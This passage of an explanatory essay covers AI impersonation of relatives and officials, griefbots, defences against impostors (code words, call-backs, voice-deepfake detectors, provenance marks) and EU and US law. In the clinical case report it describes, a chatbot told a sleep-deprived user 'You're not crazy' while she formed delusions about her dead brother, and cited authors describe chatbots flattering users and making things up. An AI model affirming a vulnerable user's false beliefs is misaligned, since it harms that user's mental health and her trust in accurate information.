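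Other impersonations have targeted individuals. The FBI warned in May and December 2025 that people were impersonating senior US officials in messages. In July 2025, a State Department cable said that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in voice and text messages, and had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. Officials said the attempt failed. The department's statement is the only public evidence that AI was used. Foreign ministers are closer to Ruth's position than primary voters are, because they may well have spoken to Rubio himself.

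### A woman and her dead brother

In all of these frauds, somebody wanted the target to believe something false. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative, although nobody was trying to deceive her. It is probably the first case of its kind that clinicians have described in a peer-reviewed journal, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

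The woman, whom they call Ms A, was 26 and worked in medicine. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of her first questions were routine, but she also asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night she gave it more and more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

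The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had supposedly left online, and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" could let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

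Several hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, with rapid speech and disorganised thoughts. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped her stimulant medication, reduced her antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions went away completely, and she left after seven days.

Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to the chatbot, which she named Alfred. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first hospital stay, after travel again left her short of sleep, the belief about her brother returned, and she also thought that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the antipsychotic that had worked before.

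Ms A had never had psychosis or mania, but she had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took a prescription stimulant, had gone without sleep, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Any of these risk factors might have contributed, and sleep loss or the stimulant might have brought on an episode without a chatbot. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who wasn't involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

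The chat logs are the strongest part of the case. Many people with psychosis believe that a television or radio is sending them messages, but a chatbot does reply to its user. Pierre and colleagues read the chatbot's replies and concluded that it played an active part in forming the first delusions. The relapse counts against that conclusion, because those delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. A single case can show that this sequence of events is possible, but not how common it is or whether the patient would have become ill that week if she had spent the night searching her brother's old web pages instead.

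The chatbot also didn't need to imitate her brother well. In the passages that Pierre and colleagues quote, it doesn't speak as him. It agreed with her often enough, and she supplied the likeness to him herself. The tests of written imitation measure whether a copy can satisfy a sceptical judge, which hardly matters for someone who badly wants the copy to be real and is too exhausted to doubt it.

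Better knowledge of AI might not have protected Ms A either. Pierre and colleagues suggest it as one way to prevent such cases, but Ms A said she had worked with language models and understood how they function. In a letter replying to the case report, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla blames the safety of individual products less than the whole idea of "AI" under which companies present them.

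Other clinicians have begun to publish similar accounts. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on his illness. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and make things up. This explanation fits Ms A well, but they call it provisional, and two or three patients are too few to confirm it.

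### Chatbots and videos that openly play the dead

Some people build a chatbot from a dead person's messages and know that it isn't the person. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian whose fiancée Jessica had died eight years earlier, did this in 2020 with a service called Project December. He gave it samples of her messages and a short description of her. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that the conversations had eased his grief, although he never believed that he was talking to her.

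In *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots. Some had the chatbot play the person who had died, while others wanted a listener, a friend, a romantic partner or someone to help them manage their emotions. They valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged or wearing out their friends. This is good evidence that some people find comfort in these chatbots. But the ten had chosen to use chatbots and were willing to discuss it, so the sample may leave out people who tried one and hated it. There was also no comparison group, and grief usually eases with time even without a chatbot.

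The same service could also hurt people. Christi Angel, who appears in the documentary *Eternal You* (2024), used Project December to talk to a simulation of a man she had loved, and it told her that he was in hell. She was distressed even though she knew she was talking to a program. Nobody at the company had planned the remark. Dependence is harder to document. A mourner who talks to a simulated husband every evening might be recovering at her own pace or putting off a life without him, and ten interviews aren't enough to tell which.

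Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, researchers at the University of Cambridge, invented three products in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024) to explore the risks of chatbots that simulate dead relatives. In the first, a woman uploads her grandmother's messages and voice notes and enjoys talking to the simulation until her free trial of the premium version ends. The simulated grandmother then starts to recommend a food delivery company. In the second, a dying mother leaves a chatbot for her eight-year-old son, which eventually begins to suggest that he will soon meet her in person. In the third, a father secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription before he dies. One of his children gets a stream of unwanted messages from the service, while the other talks to it, becomes exhausted and feels guilty about wanting to stop.

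To prevent such harm, they would require consent both from the person whose data the company uses and from the people who will talk to the chatbot. They would also limit the services to adults, require them to explain the risks and make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and give people a dignified way to retire a chatbot, perhaps with a digital funeral. These proposals are based on imagined cases, so they don't show how often companies behave badly. The consent rule also has an obvious drawback, because it would exclude the many people who die suddenly without having said what they would want. It would also have excluded Barbeau's fiancée, who had never agreed to Project December.

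Of the three cases, the grandmother who recommends takeaways is the closest to the worry about belief hijacking. Her granddaughter knows that she is artificial but may not know that a company has paid for the suggestion, which comes in the voice of someone who always wanted her to eat properly. An accurate "AI" label would do little about this, because the granddaughter would also need to know who chose the words.

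That question came up in an Arizona courtroom in May 2025, at the sentencing of the man who killed Christopher Pelkey in a 2021 road-rage shooting. Pelkey's family played an AI video in which he appeared to address the court. The figure said at the start that it was an AI recreation. It told the killer that in another life they could probably have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. She said she wasn't ready to forgive the man herself but believed her brother would have been.

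The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved the video and felt the forgiveness was genuine. He then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had asked for. Lang had also heard from many living friends and relatives, so it's impossible to say whether the video changed the sentence. But his remark suggests that he took words Wales had written as evidence of what Pelkey would have felt. They may well have been accurate, since she knew her brother. Everyone knew the video was artificial, which suggests that an openly artificial relative can still be convincing. Lang probably responded to it more warmly than he would have to the same words on paper, presented as Wales's guess at what her brother would say.

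Politicians have also used the dead in this way. In January 2024, an AI video at a political event in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu showed M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who died in 2018, praising the leadership of his son, the current chief minister. The audience knew he was dead. He might have agreed with everything in the video, but he could not object to anything he disagreed with.

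### Comparing the records

Official counts give a minimum for how much money people lose to fake relatives, barring errors and false claims in the complaints. They are poor evidence of how much of that loss AI causes, because the people who complain usually can't tell whether AI was involved. Surveys are better evidence of total losses if pollsters ask respondents about their own losses over a fixed period, but they also rely on victims' guesses about AI. The best evidence of what a machine did comes from single cases, such as Carpenter's confession and Ms A's chat logs, but these are too few and too unusual to show how common such cases are.

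The message to Ruth would probably not appear in fraud records, surveys or case reports. She would lose no money to the sender, so she would have no fraud to report, and the FBI has no category for messages that turn someone against a brother. If she never discovered the forgery, she would honestly tell a pollster that nobody had scammed her. She would also have no reason to see a doctor. The absence of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that this kind of deception is rare, but it is no reason to assume that it is common.

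## Ways to check who is speaking

To find out whether her mother wrote the message about Danny, Ruth could ask for something only her mother knows, or reach her mother some other way. Software could also examine the voice on a call, the number, the origin of a file or the message itself. Ruth would still need the bank statements to find out whether Danny took the money.

### Code words

Some families agree on a secret word that a relative must give when asking for help. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends this, and StaySafeOnline's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* says it will stop AI scams "in their tracks". Whether the word stops a scam depends largely on how the family chooses it.

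Suppose Ruth and her mother draw two words at random from a list of 2,000. That allows 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million combinations, so a single guess almost never works. A sender who made one guess for each of a million families would have a 78% chance of getting none right.

These odds apply only if the choice is random. If Ruth and her mother choose "flooded tent" because they will both remember it, anyone with their old messages can find it. A phrase built from family facts, such as a first pet or an old street, is no safer, since there may be only twenty likely candidates. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by a security company, advises families to pick something memorable, which could easily lead them to such a phrase. Two unrelated words that make a silly picture, such as "walnut ferry", are probably the best compromise. Ruth and her mother should agree on the words in person and never type them,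 or they will end up in the archive that an impostor would search.

An impostor might also get the word by asking for it. Someone using a clone of Ruth's voice could ring her mother, say she was worried about scams, and ask what their word was again. So only the person who makes the call should give the word. A caller who gets it wrong shouldn't get a second try.

The code word only works if someone asks for it, and Ruth probably wouldn't ask for it before hearing about the boiler man. An impostor who works up to the accusation over three weeks might never send a message that seemed to call for the word. A family can partly fix this by agreeing in advance to require the word for any request for money or secrecy, and for any serious accusation. The impostor might still be able to hint that Danny was short of money without being asked for it.

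There is plenty of advice about code words but very little evidence on how many families have one, or would remember to use it when frightened. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* suggested code words, but the study didn't test whether they work. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes a father, Dan Woods, who rehearsed one with his daughters. He is a digital security executive and former intelligence officer who admits to being "a little over the top" about safety, so he isn't much of a guide to what other families do. The man who rang Deborah Del Mastro about her daughter ordered her not to speak, which would have made it hard to ask for a code word even if the family had one. Researchers could test whether families remember to use a code word by staging calls a year after they agreed on one and counting how many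 asked for it.

### Calling back

A forged caller number changes only what appears on Ruth's phone. If she hangs up and dials the number she already has for her mother, the call goes to her mother's phone, however good the voice clone is. Someone who fakes the mother's number can also put a text in Ruth's existing thread with her mother, but Ruth's replies will normally go to her real mother. To hold a conversation in that thread, the impostor needs control of the mother's phone or account.

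Calling back fails if a criminal has stolen the mother's phone or persuaded the phone company to move her number to a new SIM card, because the criminal can then answer Ruth's call in her mother's voice. It also fails if Ruth rings a number that came with the message, as the "Hi Mum" fraudsters want parents to do.

Sometimes the real relative doesn't answer. WeLiveSecurity warns that scammers may follow people on social media and wait until the person they claim to have kidnapped is abroad and not checking their phone. An unanswered call then seems to confirm the story.

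Ruth therefore needs a second way to reach her mother, one that the impostor couldn't control through the same break-in. If someone has taken over her mother's computer, an email can't verify a text, because both may pass through that computer. Calling a landline or asking a neighbour with a key would be better. Talking to her mother can also correct an honest mistake, which a code word can't do. If her mother did write the message, Ruth can ask which withdrawals she means and whether she has forgotten giving Danny her card.

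Del Mastro called her daughter only after sending the money. As with code words, nobody seems to have measured how often people call the relative before they act.

### Detecting artificial voices

Ruth's phone could instead run software that listens for artificial speech. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is a forgery, and the detector catches 95% of forgeries but also raises a false alarm on 5% of genuine calls. Out of 100,000 calls:

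- 100 are forgeries, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are genuine, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Forgeries cause only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

The same detector is much more useful on calls that are already suspicious. Half of its alarms are correct if 1 call in 20 is a forgery, but 95% of them are correct if half the calls are forgeries. Ruth would do better to switch it on when a caller asks for money than to leave it running during every chat with her mother.

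Real detectors may be worse than the one in this example. On a public collection of real and fake recordings, a system described in *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) was right 95.7% of the time, and nearly all of its mistakes were fakes it had missed. But *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that when researchers tried leading detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024, a standard score called AUC fell by about half compared with earlier tests. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real recording. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a detector that fell from 0.98 to 0.49 would be useless.

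According to the same paper, none of the usual test collections contain fakes from the speech generators released in 2024 and 2025. Most of the research uses speech read aloud in a neutral tone, which sounds very different from a daughter sobbing. Most detectors also analyse a complete recording, but Ruth would want a warning during the call.

Phone lines also make detectors less reliable. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) explains that background noise, echo and phone audio cause detectors to miss fakes and to flag real voices as fake. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors on 31 datasets, gives the example of video calls, where software compresses the speech and often removes noise before anyone hears it.

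Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, trace the failures mainly to training. Researchers had trained detectors on raw fake audio, but criminals play it down a phone line. When the team, at Microsoft, built more realistic data, accuracy improved by 39% in realistic laboratory tests and 57% on a real-world benchmark. Better data also helped more than larger models, so detectors could probably improve a good deal without any new invention. But Ruth can't work out from a relative improvement how often the software would flag her real mother, which is the number that matters most in the example above.

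### Numbers, files and watermarks

Other systems are meant to record where a call or file came from, so that people don't have to judge whether it is real by how it sounds. Phone companies in the US and Canada use one called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call and one of three ratings. The highest rating means that the company knows the customer and knows they may use that number. The middle rating means that it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. The lowest means that it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature.

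A top rating is good evidence that nobody forged the number, but no evidence of who is holding the phone. A thief calling from the mother's mobile would get the same rating as the mother would. A poor rating doesn't prove much, because older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature. The system also covers only voice calls, so it wouldn't have helped with Ruth's text.

For photos, videos and recordings, the best-known standard is C2PA, which companies often market as Content Credentials. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it together with a record of how someone made or edited the file. If anyone changes the file later, the fingerprint no longer matches. A match shows that the file is the one the device or program signed, but not that its contents are true, since a camera that signs its pictures will also sign a picture of a screen. Many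 apps strip these records, so a genuine voice note from Ruth's mother could easily arrive without one.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds to its output, for example by slightly favouring certain words or by altering a sound in ways people can't hear. If a detector finds the pattern, the content very probably came from that system. If it finds nothing, a person might have made the content, an AI system that doesn't add watermarks might have made it, or editing or compression might have removed the watermark.

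Ruth needs to know whether the caller is her mother, and even a reliable mark wouldn't establish that. The European Commission explains in its transparency guidelines that the marks required by EU law show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. An artificial voice can also belong to the right person. The guidelines exempt customised voices for people with disabilities when these only convey what the user wants to say. If Ruth's mother lost her speech after a stroke and made calls with a clone of her old voice, the voice would be artificial but the caller would still be her mother.

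### Assistants that screen messages

A personal AI assistant could combine all these checks and examine the message itself. It might tell Ruth that her mother has never discussed money by text, that the sender is pushing her to distrust Danny, and that a bank statement would show whether the message is true.

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that such filters could separate manipulation from ordinary conversation. In his example, a user tells an AI to talk to a friend in the user's name until the friend adopts a certain ideology and starts to spread it. Each message would look like part of a normal discussion. The friend's assistant could compare the messages with what the user would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people change their minds, so the assistant would also have to predict how the user's real views might develop.

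Dai worries more about what this would do to honest people. Someone with a surprising new moral view might keep it to himself after his own assistant warns that sharing it would make his friend's assistant suspicious and could get him blocked. Over time, the ideas people exchanged would depend more on what would pass the filters than on what anyone thought. If the filters were wrong, people would struggle to correct them together, because any proposal to change a filter might itself be an attack.

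Supporters of filters reply that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker's AI drafts a hundred messages and sends the one most likely to mislead Ruth, an equally capable assistant can predict that it would mislead her. The assistant can point out the false step in the argument without deciding whether the sender is an impostor. If the errors in a series of messages keep favouring the same conclusion, it can treat the next one as more suspect.

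This argument is good when the two sides are equally capable, but Ruth may have a free app on her phone while the sender has something much better. Her assistant also has no information about whether Danny took the money. Because it receives only the final message and not the ninety-nine discarded drafts, it may be unable to distinguish a message chosen for its effect from one that is persuasive because it is true.

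Dai's objection is strongest for philosophy and morals, where there may be no agreed way to check an answer. It is much weaker against an assistant that only checks identity, by asking for the code word or ringing the mother's landline. Ruth could use such an assistant without letting it judge what her mother says. An assistant that judged content would also need to read years of family messages, which an impostor would want too. Whoever controlled that assistant could steer Ruth's beliefs without impersonating anyone.

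### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, one of the two parts that matter most here, has banned harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. It covers selling or using an AI system with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when these techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

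The ban covers harm to "another person", so Danny's losses could matter as well as Ruth's. It also requires a decision, so it might apply if Ruth cut off Danny's access to the account, but probably wouldn't if she only trusted him less. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, an AI system can break the rule without any human intending it to manipulate people. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

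The second part is Article 50, on transparency, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, developers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, sound, images and video. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must label it in a way people can see or hear. Text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest, so a private message about Danny does not need one. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking these rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

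The Commission's guidance requires AI agents to disclose what they are and whom they act for, which would help Ruth if everyone obeyed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they must do this at every new interaction, so her mother's assistant would have to identify itself whenever it started a conversation with Ruth.

In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that judges in private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of that law. The $6 million fine for the fake Biden call was based on a separate law against forging caller ID to defraud or harm people.

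The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), in force since 1 April 2024, lets the agency go straight to federal court to recover money from scammers, according to The Record's *FTC wants to crack down on AI impersonation of individuals*. It doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals, such as a victim's mother. The FTC proposed extending it to individuals and asked whether it should also cover AI companies that know, or have reason to know, that people are using their products for harmful impersonation. The FTC doesn't appear to have finalized either change.

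| Rule | The impostor | A platform that only carries the message | The AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU duty to reveal that a system is AI | No | No | Yes |
| EU duty to mark AI output | No | No | Yes |
| EU duty to label deep fakes | Yes, for sound, images and video | No | Only for deep fakes it makes itself |
| US rule on AI voices in calls | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |
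| US rule on impersonating government and businesses | Yes, but not for posing as a relative | No | No |

The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the Commission doesn't count criminal activity as personal, even when nobody makes money from it. An impostor who commits a crime therefore can't claim the exemption, though a jealous cousin who imitated Ruth's mother without committing one might still qualify. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act doesn't require this of platforms that only transmit other people's content.

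In practice, these rules put most pressure on established developers, because regulators can find them and they have revenue to fine. Someone already willing to commit fraud won't add a label. The marking duty covers open-source systems, but the guidelines exempt free, open-source components that aren't complete AI systems, including some models. An impostor could use these to build an unmarked system at home, and the duty to mark its output might then fall on the impostor.

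Ordinary criminal law is often more useful against the impostor. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls to Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports that US federal prosecutors charged three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives, and that the Justice Department has a new task force. But US federal fraud law mainly covers schemes to obtain money or property, so it applies much better to a fake kidnapping for ransom than to an attempt to turn a sister against her brother.

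New laws are closing some of the gaps. *Gov. Green signs bills targeting 'deepfakes'* (Maui News, July 2026) reports that Hawaii's governor signed a bill aimed at digital imitations of a person's voice, face or likeness. In June, the US Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). The bill would create the first federal right over AI replicas of a person's voice and likeness, and make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (Tech Times, 2026). The committee's vote doesn't make the bill law, and even if it passed, having platforms remove public fakes on request would do little about a private call.

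### When the relative is real

All of these checks can reject the real person. In the detector example, a phone that hung up on every flagged call would cut off about 53 genuine callers for each forgery it stopped. A code word can also fail, since an 84-year-old woman who has just fallen downstairs may not remember "walnut ferry".

Real relatives can also seem like impostors in an emergency. A mother whose car has crashed may call from a stranger's phone, sound unlike herself, be unable to talk for long, and need help at once. A daughter who has learned to distrust unknown numbers, strange voices and urgent requests may then distrust her mother's call. Researchers have measured how often people wrongly judge real voices and messages to be artificial, but apparently not how often families turn away a relative in trouble.

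Ruth can limit this harm by deciding what to do separately from deciding whom to believe. Suppose a caller says her mother is in hospital, and suppose staying away from a real emergency would be 50 times as bad as a wasted journey. Ruth should go if the chance that the call is real is more than 1 in 51, or about 2%, and she can ring the hospital on the way. If a caller demands £5,000, she should check first, because she may never get the money back if the call is false, and a few minutes' delay will usually do little harm if it is real. She can wait to judge the accusation against Danny until she has seen the bank statements.

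General suspicion also helps people who have something to hide. Legal scholars call this the "liar's dividend". If Danny has taken the money and their mother did text Ruth about it, he can say that a machine wrote the message. Their mother would then have to prove who she was before anyone looked at her account.
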